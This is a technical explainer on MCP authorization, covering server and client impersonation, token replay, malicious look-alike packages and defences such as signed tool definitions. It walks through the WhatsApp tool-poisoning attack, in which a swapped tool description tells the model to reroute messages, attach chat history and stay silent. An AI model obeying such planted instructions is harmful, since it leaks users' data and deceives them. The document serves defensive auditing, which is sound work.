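# Impersonation and Token Replay in Tool-Calling Protocols for AI Agents, and How to Audit for Them

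## How an agent connects to a tool and proves whom it acts for

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications use outside tools and data. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, but the model only produces text. To read a file or query a database, it writes the tool's name and inputs, and ordinary software makes the call. MCP fixes the format of that call so that one application can work with tools from many makers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the protocol in November 2024. According to McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, the project moved in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts.

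MCP is now very widely used. On 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build MCP software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a more cautious figure of over 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so these numbers are better evidence of growth than of how many servers are running.

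Each tool call is made on somebody's authority. A file store that receives a request for a confidential document must check whom the request is made for and whether that person agreed to it. Attackers exploit mistakes in these checks. In impersonation, an attacker passes itself off as a server, client, user or login service. In token replay, an attacker reuses a valid credential from a place, or at a server, for which it was not issued.

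MCP does not require these checks. In the newest version, dated 2026-07-28, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) keeps authorization optional. Remote servers "should" authenticate their connections under the same version, but in specifications "should" is a strong recommendation and only "must" is a requirement. A server that accepts requests from anyone can therefore still conform.

### Hosts, clients and servers

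The host is the AI application that the user runs, such as a desktop assistant or a coding tool. It contains one or more clients, which implement the protocol. Each client connects to exactly one server, a program that offers tools. An assistant that uses separate servers for a file store, a calendar and a database therefore runs three clients.

In version 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol, *Architecture* (2026) gives most of the security work to the host. The host decides which connections to permit, enforces consent and keeps the full conversation to itself. Servers should receive only the context they need and should not be able to see into one another. These are design principles, and no message in the protocol proves that a host follows them, so a server cannot find out how carefully the host asked its user for permission.

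### Messages and transports

Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for calling a function in another program by sending it structured text. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) specifies that, in version 2024-11-05, a request carries an identifier and a method name, and the response repeats that identifier. A notification has no identifier and requires no reply. The identifier only matches a response to its request and doesn't prove who sent either.

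These messages can travel by two routes. The local one is stdio, short for standard input and output. In version 2026-07-28, as described in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server as a process on the same machine, writes messages to its input and reads replies from its output, one message per line. This route has no login step, and under the specification stdio servers should take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings passed to the program when it starts. The security of this route depends mostly on whether the user launched the right program.

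Remote servers use Streamable HTTP, which runs over HTTP, the web's protocol. In version 2026-07-28, according to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server offers a single web address and the client sends every message to it as a separate HTTP POST request. The client also copies the method and the tool's name into the HTTP headers, the labelled lines that precede the body of a request. Gateways, the proxies that some organisations place between clients and servers, can then route and inspect calls without reading the body. A server that reads the body must reject a request whose headers and body don't match.

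A server on the user's own machine can also use HTTP, which exposes it to DNS rebinding. In this attack, the attacker changes where a web page's domain name points, so that the browser sends the page's requests to a program on the user's computer. Servers must therefore check the Origin header, which identifies the site a request came from, and local servers should listen only on the machine's internal address.

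### One tool call, from request to result

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a desktop assistant to pull the third-quarter board deck from the company's file store, which is a remote MCP server.

The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the name, description and expected inputs of each tool it offers. The host passes these to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The client then sends a `tools/call` request, the server runs the tool, and the client passes the result back to the model. Model Context Protocol (2025) specifies this order for version 2025-11-25, and the order is the same in version 2026-07-28. In the newer version, the server can also reply that it needs something first, such as the user's confirmation, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached.

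In version 2026-07-28 the call for the board deck might look like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: files.example.com
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: fetch_document

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "fetch_document",
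    "arguments": { "title": "Q3 board deck" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "desk-assistant", "version": "4.2"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

Two parts of this request bear on identity. The client fills in the `clientInfo` field itself and can put any name there, so the field doesn't prove who the client is. The `Authorization` header carries an access token, a credential that the server can check.

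### How the client obtains a token

MCP uses OAuth 2.1 for login, the current draft of a framework that lets a person authorise one program to act for them at another service without giving that program their password. The MCP client is the program requesting access, and the MCP server holds what the user wants to protect. An authorization server signs the user in, asks for consent and issues tokens. It may belong to the same organisation as the MCP server or to a different one.

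Under version 2026-07-28 the login runs as follows.

1. The client sends a request with no token, and the MCP server refuses it with HTTP status 401. The refusal normally includes the address of a metadata document. If it does not, the client looks in standard locations on the server's domain. The document lists at least one authorization server, and the client fetches that server's own metadata to learn where to send the user and which features the server supports. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to discard this metadata unless the issuer (the authorization server's identifier) in it is identical to the one the client used to look it up.

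2. The client needs an identifier of its own, so that the authorization server knows which program is asking. It may already have one from an earlier arrangement. If not, the preferred method is to use a web address that leads to a description of the client.

3. The client generates a random secret, the verifier, and computes a hash of it, the challenge. This is Proof Key for Code Exchange, or PKCE. With the method that MCP prescribes, S256, the challenge is the SHA-256 hash of the verifier in a text encoding. Nobody can feasibly work back from the challenge to the verifier.

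4. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The address includes the challenge, the permissions it wants (scopes) and a `resource` parameter that names the MCP server for which it wants the token. The user signs in there and approves or refuses. The password never passes through the client.

5. After approval, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client's address with an authorization code, a temporary voucher for a token. It should add its issuer identifier, which the client must compare with the one it recorded earlier.

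6. The client sends the code, the verifier and the `resource` parameter directly to the authorization server. That server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge. Somebody who intercepted the code on its way through the browser has no verifier, and the code is useless to them.

7. The authorization server returns an access token, and the client repeats its original request with the token in the `Authorization` header. It must send the token with every later request as well, and must never put it in the web address.

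The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for a new access token without asking the user again. This allows access tokens to be short-lived, which limits the damage if one leaks, but it makes refresh tokens more useful to an attacker than access tokens. For public clients, such as desktop applications, which cannot keep a permanent secret, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the authorization server to rotate refresh tokens, issuing a new one at each use and retiring the old one.

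A client can discover partway through a task that its token does not cover some operation. Under 2026-07-28, the server should then reply with status 403 and name the missing scopes, and the client can ask the user for a wider grant. But Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records the user's consent once, when the user grants it, while the agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never pictured. A valid token is therefore good evidence that the user approved the client at some point but weak evidence that the user wanted the current call. Some clients act on their own account rather than for a user, and their tokens identify a program.

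### What a token contains

MCP does not prescribe a token format. Many authorization servers issue JSON Web Tokens, which consist of a header, a payload and a digital signature. The payload is encoded but usually not encrypted, so anyone who holds the token can read it. Nobody can alter it without invalidating the signature. For the board deck, the decoded payload might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
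  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1791194400,
  "jti": "5f0c9a7e-31d2"
}
```

| Field | Meaning | Use to the MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Issuer: the authorization server that created the token | Shows whose key should verify the signature, and whether the server trusts that issuer at all |
| `sub` | Subject: the user for whom the client acts | Identifies the person, but only together with `iss`, since two issuers can each have a "user-4821" |
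| `aud` | Audience: the server for which the issuer created the token | The server must reject a token that is meant for another |
| `scope` | The permissions that the user granted | Allows reading here, and nothing else |
| `exp` | Expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970 | This one expires at 10:00 UTC on 5 October 2026 |
| `jti` | A unique identifier for this token | Distinguishes one token from another without exposing the token itself |

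RFC 9068, the profile for access tokens in this form, also requires an issue time and the client's identifier. Other authorization servers issue opaque strings, so the MCP server has to query the authorization server to find out what a token stands for.

None of these fields describes the user's instruction to the agent or identifies the party presenting the token. The token is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it.

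### What each party can check, and what it must trust

During login, the user can read the address in the browser, and version 2026-07-28 of the protocol requires the authorization server to display the hostname it will send the user back to. After login, the user depends on the host, because the protocol gives them no way to confirm that the assistant stores tokens safely or asks before it deletes something.

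The client has more evidence of whom it is connecting to. HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, ties a remote server to its domain name, and the issuer checks tie a login to a particular authorization server. But the client learns which authorization server to use from the MCP server, so a dishonest MCP server can choose which one the client uses. The client also cannot tell whether a domain belongs to the company the user has in mind, or whether a tool does what its description promises. Model Context Protocol's interest group on authorization leaves server identity, provenance and trust signalling to other groups.

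An MCP server can verify a token's signature, issuer, audience, expiry and scope, but not that the program presenting the token is the one that obtained it. The protocol also does not cover how a host signs in its own users, so the server cannot confirm that the person at the keyboard is the one who approved the login.

The authorization server can verify that somebody signed in to the account and that the program redeeming a code also began the login, but it has less evidence of what that program is. A desktop application usually receives its code at `localhost`, an address on the user's own machine where any local program may be listening. According to the Model Context Protocol security rules, client metadata documents cannot by themselves prevent impersonation at `localhost`.

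An MCP server may call other services, such as a storage system or another company's API. Since version 2025-06-18 of the MCP specification, the server must not forward the client's token to these services and must obtain a separate one. The service it calls then treats the MCP server as the caller. Unless the new token names the user, that service has to trust the MCP server to identify whom the call is for.

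*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) argues that the newest version adds no fundamentally new authorization concepts and mainly makes existing relationships of this kind explicit enough to verify. That seems right for the link between client and authorization server, where most of the new checks apply. The host's conduct and the honesty of a tool are still matters of trust.

### Where an attacker can stand

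A user may add a malicious server by mistake, or an honest server may change hands and become malicious. Clients send tokens to the malicious server, which can try each one at other servers that trust the same issuer. This is why the audience field matters so much. The malicious server can also write tool descriptions and results to steer the model, and point the client to a login service of its choosing.

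An attacker who controls a client can seek the user's consent under a familiar name, or have the client wait on `localhost` for an authorization code meant for another application. Some MCP servers forward requests to an outside service under a single fixed client identity, which may let an attacker's client use consent that the user earlier gave to another client. This is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for the wrong party.

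A malicious authorization server is dangerous mainly to clients that also use an honest one. In a mix-up attack, it tries to make the client send it a code or token from the honest server. McCaffrey notes that an MCP client application typically connects to many servers, so the conditions for this attack are common.

An attacker who steals a token can use it without having any role in the protocol. The token may come from the client's storage, or from a cache or log on the server, and the attacker's requests then look legitimate to the MCP server. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because it protects the authorization code, not the token exchanged for it. A gateway that records full headers also accumulates credentials that anyone with access to those records can use.

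### How the rules changed between versions

Version 2024-11-05 of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no authorization rules in its core. Version 2025-03-26 added the first set, adopting OAuth 2.1 and allowing an MCP server to act as its own authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The next version separated the two roles, so MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or sign users in, according to Parecki (2025), an editor of the OAuth 2.1 draft. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) and a later *Key Changes* list the revisions that followed.

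| Version | Authorization rules |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | None in the core specification; clients and servers may agree on their own scheme |
| 2025-03-26 | Optional OAuth 2.1 login; PKCE for all clients; the MCP server may issue its own tokens |
| 2025-06-18 | MCP servers publish the address of their authorization server; clients name the target server when they request a token; servers check the audience and may not forward tokens |
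| 2025-11-25 | Client metadata documents become the recommended way to register; clients must refuse to proceed if the authorization server's metadata shows no PKCE support |
| 2026-07-28 | Clients check the issuer in the login response when it is present, and keep credentials separate for each issuer; dynamic registration, the older automatic method, becomes deprecated; protocol-level sessions disappear |

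The 2025-03-26 version already required PKCE, and the 2025-11-25 version added the requirement to use S256 whenever the client is technically capable of it. Dissanayaka dates mandatory PKCE with S256 to 2025-11-25, which is correct only for the S256 rule.

Older versions stay in wide use after a new one appears. In January 2026 Stack Overflow (2026) described 2025-06-18 as more widely implemented than 2025-11-25, and when 2026-07-28 came out the Agentic AI Foundation wrote that most enterprises were running 2025-11-25. An auditor therefore has to identify the version a server uses before judging whether it breaks a rule. For remote servers, the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header usually identifies it. However, a server that still supports clients from before 2025-06-18 may treat a request without that header as version 2025-03-26, whose authorization rules contain no explicit audience check.

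## Servers that pose as other servers

A server impersonates another when a user, host or model mistakes it for that server. For example, a server that carries the name of a well-known email company but comes from someone unconnected to the company is an impersonator. A wallpaper tool from an unknown developer that also copies the user's documents is malicious, but it does not pose as another server. Checking who published each program would expose the fake email server but would not flag the wallpaper tool.

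The difference between an openly malicious server and an impersonator is less clear when several servers share a host. The malicious server can give its tool a name that belongs to another server, or write instructions that change how the model uses another server's tools, while the user still believes that an honest server is doing what they asked for.

### What a certificate and a server's name prove

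HTTPS uses a certificate from TLS, its encryption layer, to tie a server to its domain. The certificate proves only that whoever runs the server controls that domain. If the company's file store is at `files.example.com`, an attacker who registers `files-example.com` can get a certificate for that address, and the client will accept it. Metere (2026) writes in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*: "A valid certificate for evil.example is still a valid certificate." OAuth doesn't fill this gap, because it determines only whether the user may use the server. The host still can't tell whether the organisation accepts that server as a source of tools. Local stdio servers present no certificate.

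A server can also state its own name and version, in a field called `serverInfo`. Through version 2025-11-25, the server sent this field once, in an opening handshake. Version 2026-07-28 removed the handshake, and servers should now attach the field to every result. The Model Context Protocol specification for that version states that the protocol does not verify the name and that software should not rely on it for security decisions. The attacker at `files-example.com` can give its server the same name as the real one. A host that shows this name beside an approval button helps the impersonator, and would do better to show the address or package that the user configured.

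### Look-alike packages and registry entries

The best-documented real case concerns Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses. Postmark maintained an MCP server on GitHub, a site for sharing source code, but had not published it on npm, the public library from which JavaScript programmers install packages. In September 2025, somebody else published an npm package called `postmark-mcp`. Koi, a security firm whose software flagged the package, found that the publisher had copied Postmark's code. Fifteen versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every email to an outside address. Postmark confirmed it had no part in the package.

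Koi's account of the code is more reliable than its account of the harm. It describes a tool that earned trust over months, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Snyk's vulnerability database entry, *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp* (2025), is dated 26 September. Koi guessed that 300 organisations were sending the attacker between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Paubox, an email security company, gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. Some downloads of any npm package are automated, so the number of victims is unknown. The publisher deleted the package after Koi made contact, but installed copies kept working, with the extra line in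 them.

The added line was in the server's code, so the tool's name, description and inputs could stay the same. A client that inspected them would have found no change.

Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a more elaborate copy. Attackers cloned a server by the developer Tomek Korbak that lets assistants read health data from Oura's rings. They added further copies and contributors to make the clone look popular, and got it listed on MCP Market, a directory of servers. The visible source code matched the original, but the download also contained a script that installed StealC, a program that collects browser passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Straiker, which sells protection against such servers, attributes the campaign to an established malware operation, SmartLoader, because the methods match. Its evidence against particular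 GitHub accounts is weaker, consisting largely of creation dates, similar activity and the missing credit to Korbak.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides to see how malicious servers could reach users. It attributes 34% of the routes to typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a name that differs from a real one by a letter or two. Compromised upstream packages make up 28%, misleading tutorials 23% and poorly vetted marketplaces 15%. These shares don't show how often attackers used each route. The more telling finding is that 73% of the guides instruct readers to run code straight from a GitHub address without checking its integrity.

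The official MCP Registry, a catalogue of public servers that is still in preview, addresses part of this problem by tying each server's name to its publisher's GitHub account or domain. According to Model Context Protocol, a publisher who signs in through GitHub receives names that begin with `io.github.` and the username. A publisher who proves control of a domain, through a DNS record or a file on the site, receives names that begin with the domain in reverse. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under the organisation's name. The author of the fake package could not have used Postmark's domain there, but could have published `io.github.someone/postmark-mcp`, and a user who read only the last part of the name would have missed the difference. The registry's policy is to remove malware and spam, but Model Context Protocol tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

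A registry entry points to a package stored elsewhere, so the registry must check that the entry and the package belong together. According to Joshua Berkowitz, it looks for the server's name inside the npm package or in a label on a container image, a ready-to-run bundle of software. Fluid Attacks' *Insecure functionality* describes a flaw in the container check that let a publisher claim any public image on an approved host, regardless of its label. The flaw did not let publishers register names outside their namespace, but an entry no longer proved that the image was theirs.

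### Tool names that collide

A call can go to the wrong server even when the user has installed the right one. The model gives only the tool's name, so the host must work out which client should carry the call. For protocol version 2026-07-28, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls for tool names to be unique within each server but not across servers. Suppose the file store and an attacker's server both offer `fetch_document`. A host that keeps one flat list of names may overwrite one entry with the other and send the attacker's server the request for the board deck. The file store's token stays safe, because each client sends its own server's credentials. But the attacker can return a forged document and see the call's inputs, which are the valuable part when a tool sends email or scans files.

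*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes an attack on a hypothetical tool called "SecureDocs Scanner". The attacker copies the tool's name, description, input format and claimed maker. The client then either shows two identical entries or merges them and keeps one arbitrarily, such as the one it discovered first. The fake scanner uploads each document and reports that it found no personal data.

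Version 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol recommends putting a server identifier in front of each tool name. The protocol advises against using the name in `serverInfo` for this, because two servers may give the same one. The host should therefore assign the prefix from the user's configuration. A gateway that merges several servers into one list should follow the same rule. A prefix determines which server receives a call, but the model may still choose the attacker's tool if its description sounds more suitable.

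### Descriptions that steer another server's tools

The tool descriptions that the host passes to the model can contain instructions unrelated to the tool, and the model may follow them. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this technique tool poisoning. Bhatt and colleagues use the same term for a copied tool such as the false scanner, so readers of an incident report have to check which attack it means. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that the description affects the model before any tool is called. A host that asks for approval only at each call therefore cannot keep the instructions from reaching the model.

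A week after its first notice, Invariant Labs published a full demonstration of an attack in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The user's assistant, for example the coding tool Cursor, was connected to a legitimate server for WhatsApp messages and to a second server that the attacker controlled.

1. The attacker's server offered one harmless tool that returns a fact of the day. The user read the description and approved it.

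2. The second time the server started, it sent a different description for the same tool. The new text claimed that WhatsApp messages had to pass through a proxy number, and told the model to change the recipient accordingly. It also told the model to append the user's recent chats to the message and to keep quiet about it.

3. The user asked the assistant to send an ordinary message. The model called the honest server's `send_message` tool with the attacker's number and the chat history in the inputs.

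4. Cursor asked the user to confirm. The dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, because a long run of spaces pushed the stolen text out of view to the right.

5. The honest server sent the message, and WhatsApp delivered it to the attacker.

The attack worked without any call to the attacker's tool. The model sent the chat history through a server that was supposed to have access, so running the attacker's server in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, would not have stopped the attack. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the message was addressed to the attacker. The chat history did have to be in the model's context already, from an earlier request to list chats.

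In a second experiment, Invariant Labs used no malicious server. The attacker sent the target a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, which the model read when it listed the chats. The model then leaked the user's contacts. This version was harder to get working, and the text had to imitate the end of a genuine record in the chat list. Defences based on server identity would not stop this attack, since every server was genuine. Both experiments show that the attack was possible with the assistants of April 2025, but Invariant Labs gave no success rates.

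### Definitions that change after approval

The swap in step 2 is commonly known as a rug pull. Invariant Labs found that some clients showed the user a tool's description at first but did not tell the user about later changes. The protocol does little to make clients report them. Version 2026-07-28 allows a server's tool list to change over time. A server that has declared support for change notices should send one to subscribed clients, but a dishonest server can simply not send it. The rules for tools do not require the host to ask the user again.

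The same version also lets the list depend on the permissions in the caller's token, so that users see only the tools they may use. Legitimate servers will therefore send different lists to different people. A malicious server could also vary its list and show the harmful description to only one target. Invariant Labs notes that its own design could confine an attack to a short period or a particular group. An auditor who fetches the list from a test account may see only the clean version.

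A server can also change its behaviour without changing its definition. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that keeps its version number at 1.0 while its code starts searching the user's documents for financial terms. The fake Postmark package worked much the same way.

### How much the protocol adds

Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure how much MCP itself contributes to such attacks. They analysed what they call version 1.0, dated December 2024, when the version in force was 2024-11-05. They assume an attacker who controls one of several servers, or plants text in material that a server fetches, but cannot alter the model or the host.

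They point to three weaknesses. Servers declare their own capabilities without an outside check. Servers can submit prompts in the user's role through sampling, a feature that lets them ask the host's model to write text. Hosts put the output of all servers into one context without isolating one server's output from another's.

They wrapped tools from existing security benchmarks as MCP servers and ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Of the scenarios, 312 came from the benchmark InjecAgent, 398 from the benchmark AgentDojo, and 137 were new. As a baseline, they gave the models the same tools through direct function calls, with the same attack texts. The last column shows the results with AttestMCP, the extension they propose.

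| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in fetched content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attack passing from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompt submitted through sampling | No equivalent | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Maloyan and Namiot summarise the increase in attack success from MCP as 23–41%, but the differences are in percentage points, and the smallest is 16.6. The success rate also rose with the number of servers, from 58.4% with one compromised server among two to 78.3% with one among five.

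Under AttestMCP, a server must present a certificate that lists its capabilities and comes from a recognised authority, and every message includes a code that ties the message to the server. The host labels sampling requests with their origin and asks the user before data pass from one server to another. A timestamp and a one-time number guard against replayed messages. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per message, much shorter than the time a model takes to respond.

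The 8.7% reported for AttestMCP should be treated with caution because AttestMCP asks the user by default, yet the figure matches the result of a complete ban on cross-server flows. In a separate test of isolation, the ban cut cross-server attacks to 8.7%, but agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks. Asking the user cut attacks to 31.7%, and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks. Certificates and message codes might explain some of the gap, but the evaluation did not measure their effects separately. Its results also depend on users reading each prompt carefully, and the researchers did not test attackers who tried to get round AttestMCP.

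These results are only indirect evidence about impersonation, because the scenarios test whether text from a hostile source can redirect a model, not whether a user would install a look-alike server. The models also date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants. Sampling has changed too. In version 2026-07-28, a server can request sampling only as part of answering a client's request, which removes unprompted requests but does not label the text as the server's. The comparison between isolation settings will probably hold up best, because it depends on which data the host allows to move between servers.

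### What each remedy would have stopped

The simplest remedy is to record a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data change. A host can store a hash of the package it installs, or of each tool's definition (its name, description and input format). PolicyLayer, which sells controls for MCP tools, recommends pinning servers by package hash and requiring fresh approval when a tool list changes. With a remote server, the user has no package to hash and can hash only the tool definitions.

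Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), in which a tool's maker signs each definition with a private key and the client verifies the signature with the matching public key. The client also stores the approved version number and a hash, and asks the user to approve the tool again if the version rises or if the content changes under the same version number. To catch changes in the code behind the definition, the maker can include a hash of the tool's interface with other services, although a harmful line of code that uses the same interface would not change that hash. Bhatt and colleagues published a sample implementation but no measurements. The scheme also depends on getting the right keys to clients, because an impersonator can sign its own copy with its own key.

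Metere's attested admission moves the choice of servers to the organisation that runs the host. A server publishes a signed document at a fixed address on its domain, and the host checks the signature against a list of keys fixed at startup. The document states what sensitivity of data the server may handle, and can name the domains for which it is valid. For each admitted server, the host also keeps a list of permitted tools and refuses calls to any others before it sends anything.

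In Metere's tests, the host denied 27,025 distinct variations on permitted tool names and 14,378 forged documents, all written by a language model. These totals are less impressive than they look, because the host compares names exactly and the model had no signing key. A smaller set of tests was more informative. It revealed that the host accepted a valid document from the wrong domain, a flaw Metere then fixed. Public servers don't yet publish such documents, so the trial with Google's Gmail server used the operator's own signed configuration instead.

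| Remedy | Fake Postmark package | WhatsApp demonstration | Copied tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the package | Keeps a clean version in place until somebody accepts 1.0.16 | No help: the same code sent both descriptions | No help |
| Hash of tool definitions | No help if the definition stays the same | Flags the new description | No help: the copy is a new tool |
| Signed definitions (ETDI) | Helps if the client expects Postmark's key | Asks the user to approve the new description | Exposes the copy if the client knows the real maker's key |
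| Attested admission and a tool list | Blocks the server unless the operator approves it | Helps only if the host also hides descriptions from servers it has not admitted | Sends calls only to the approved server |
| Registry name check | Shows another publisher, if the user looks there | No help | No help |

The WhatsApp entry for attested admission reflects the scope of Metere's guarantees, which concern calls. The host checks a server before sending it the first call, but the WhatsApp attack needed only a description in the model's context, not a call to the malicious server. A host that lists tools before checking servers would still be exposed.

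### A genuine server whose owner turns malicious

Suppose Postmark had published and signed the package itself, earned an entry in the registry, and then sold the product and its signing keys to a dishonest buyer. The name would still be correct and every signature valid. Metere's paper and Maloyan and Namiot's paper both state that their schemes do not protect against an approved server that misbehaves. ETDI would ask the user to approve a changed definition, but the buyer could change only the code. Pinning the package hash would protect the user until the next update, when somebody would have to read the new code before accepting it. If the server were remote, the buyer could change its code and the user would have nothing to compare.

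Other controls can limit the damage. A list of permitted tools stops a server that has turned malicious from adding a tool that deletes a mailbox, and narrow token permissions restrict what its existing tools can reach. Neither would have caught the blind copy, because the server was supposed to send email. Restricting which network addresses the server may contact would probably have missed it too, if the extra recipient was part of an ordinary request to Postmark. The sign of trouble was in the email records, which both Koi and Postmark told users to check.

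Once somebody notices an impostor server, the host needs a way to withdraw trust. Maloyan and Namiot propose shared revocation lists, with emergency entries taking effect within four hours. The four hours would start only when somebody reported the server, and for the fake Postmark package, nine days passed between the malicious release and Snyk's entry. Metere's scheme can set an expiry date for a signing key but leaves revocation to future work.

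## Clients that pose as other clients

An MCP server usually cannot confirm which program is calling it, since any program can copy the name in `clientInfo`. A secret shared with the authorization server would be better proof, and a web application can keep one on its owner's computers. But anyone who downloads a desktop assistant or command-line tool can extract a secret built into it, and every copy contains the same secret.

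PKCE does not fill this gap, because an impersonator that begins the login itself holds a perfectly good verifier.

The user has to catch the impersonator on the consent page, where the authorization server shows which client wants access. The server needs at least a name to display and a redirect address, where it sends the authorization code after approval. In an example from the Model Context Protocol, a malicious program calls itself Claude Desktop so that users approve it because they recognise the name. How reliable the name and address are depends on how the client obtained its identity.

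### Three ways to obtain an identity

With pre-registration, the client's developer or a user registers the client with the authorization server in advance and receives a client ID, so somebody can check who is registering it before any login takes place. But the developer cannot register with servers that did not exist when the client shipped, and Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, consider managing these credentials by hand a poor experience for users.

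With Dynamic Client Registration, a client registers automatically by sending its name and redirect addresses to a registration endpoint, and the authorization server returns a new client ID. In an open deployment, anyone can register a client under any name.

A Client ID Metadata Document reverses the arrangement. The client's developer publishes a description on the web, and its HTTPS address serves as the client ID. For the desktop assistant in the earlier example, the file might be:

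```json
{
  "client_id": "https://desk-assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Desk Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

When a login request arrives with this client ID, the authorization server fetches the file. Under version 2026-07-28, Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the server to check that the `client_id` in the file matches the file's address exactly and that the file lists the redirect address in the request. Because the file comes over HTTPS from `desk-assistant.example`, whoever controls that domain chose the redirect addresses in it.

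The client still supplies its own name and logo, and neither is proof of its identity. An attacker who registers `desk-assistant-login.example` can publish a document with the name "Desk Assistant" and the real logo. The newest draft of the standard, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), forbids authorization servers to require that the client's home page be on the same domain as its ID, so the fake can link to the genuine company's website. The draft recommends showing the client ID's hostname on the consent page and allows a server to withhold names and logos until somebody has reviewed the client. It also warns that if a developer lets the domain expire, the next owner can take over the client's identity.

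| Method | What the authorization server can establish | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Somebody registered this client ID and its redirect addresses in advance, perhaps after a review | That the program now using the ID is the registered one, if it is a public client |
| Dynamic registration | Somebody asked for this client ID with these redirect addresses | The name, the maker and the program |
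| Metadata document | The domain's owner published these redirect addresses | The name and logo, and that the program using the address belongs to the domain's owner |

Version 2026-07-28 recommends that clients use a pre-registered ID if they have one, then try a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and ask the user to enter the details as a last resort.

### Why the protocol deprecated dynamic registration

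Version 2026-07-28 deprecates dynamic registration but doesn't forbid it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers could remove it no earlier than the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, and they may wait longer. A registration endpoint is therefore a risk for an auditor to examine, but not a breach of the protocol.

Many of the reasons are operational. Every installation of an application may register separately, so the same assistant on two computers gets two IDs and the authorization server's database keeps growing. An attacker can also flood the database, since anyone can write to it without signing in. According to Model Context Protocol, an administrator may find hundreds or thousands of records for one application. An impostor's record is hard to pick out among so many. With metadata documents, all copies of Claude Desktop share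 one address, according to GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)*.

The security risk arises because an attacker chooses the redirect address. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on a server that gives coding tools access to error-monitoring data.

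1. The attacker registers a client whose redirect address is on the attacker's own site, and receives a genuine client ID.
2. The attacker builds a login link with that ID and persuades the victim to click it.
3. The victim signs in at the real authorization server and approves.
4. The server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token.

The researchers received a CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) for this case and confirmed the same registration flaw in 114 of the 119 servers they tested. PKCE does not prevent the attack, because the attacker created the link and so has the verifier. Some servers accepted client IDs that nobody had registered, so the attacker could skip step 1.

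Since version 2026-07-28, clients that register dynamically must state whether they are native applications, which run on the user's device, or web applications. An authorization server can then reject a native client that asks for an unencrypted redirect to anywhere but `localhost`, as in Duende Software's (2026) sample code for its own product. This check catches inconsistent requests, but an attacker can pass it by registering as a web application with an ordinary HTTPS address.

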